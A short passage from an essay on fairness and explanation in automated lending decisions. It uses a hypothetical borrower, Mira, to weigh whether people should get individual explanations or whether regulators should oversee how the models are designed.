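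Neither level of explanation is enough to judge whether the lender wronged Mira. One common standard of fairness, which Muralidharan and Savulescu mention among the aims of transparency, is to treat relevantly similar cases alike. Mira can see from the mechanism that the table treats everyone with her job alike. But whether having the same job makes two people relevantly similar is both a statistical and a moral question. The training records are evidence on the statistical question, but they can't settle whether it is fair to ignore ten years of paid rent.

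Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, cited in Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), argue that institutions should justify their design choices to regulators or other oversight bodies instead of to individuals. A regulator can inspect all the records, compare groups and order a lender to retrain its model, none of which Mira can do. But a regulator may never look at a small lender's table unless somebody complains, and Mira is much more likely to complain if she knows about the ten borrowers.
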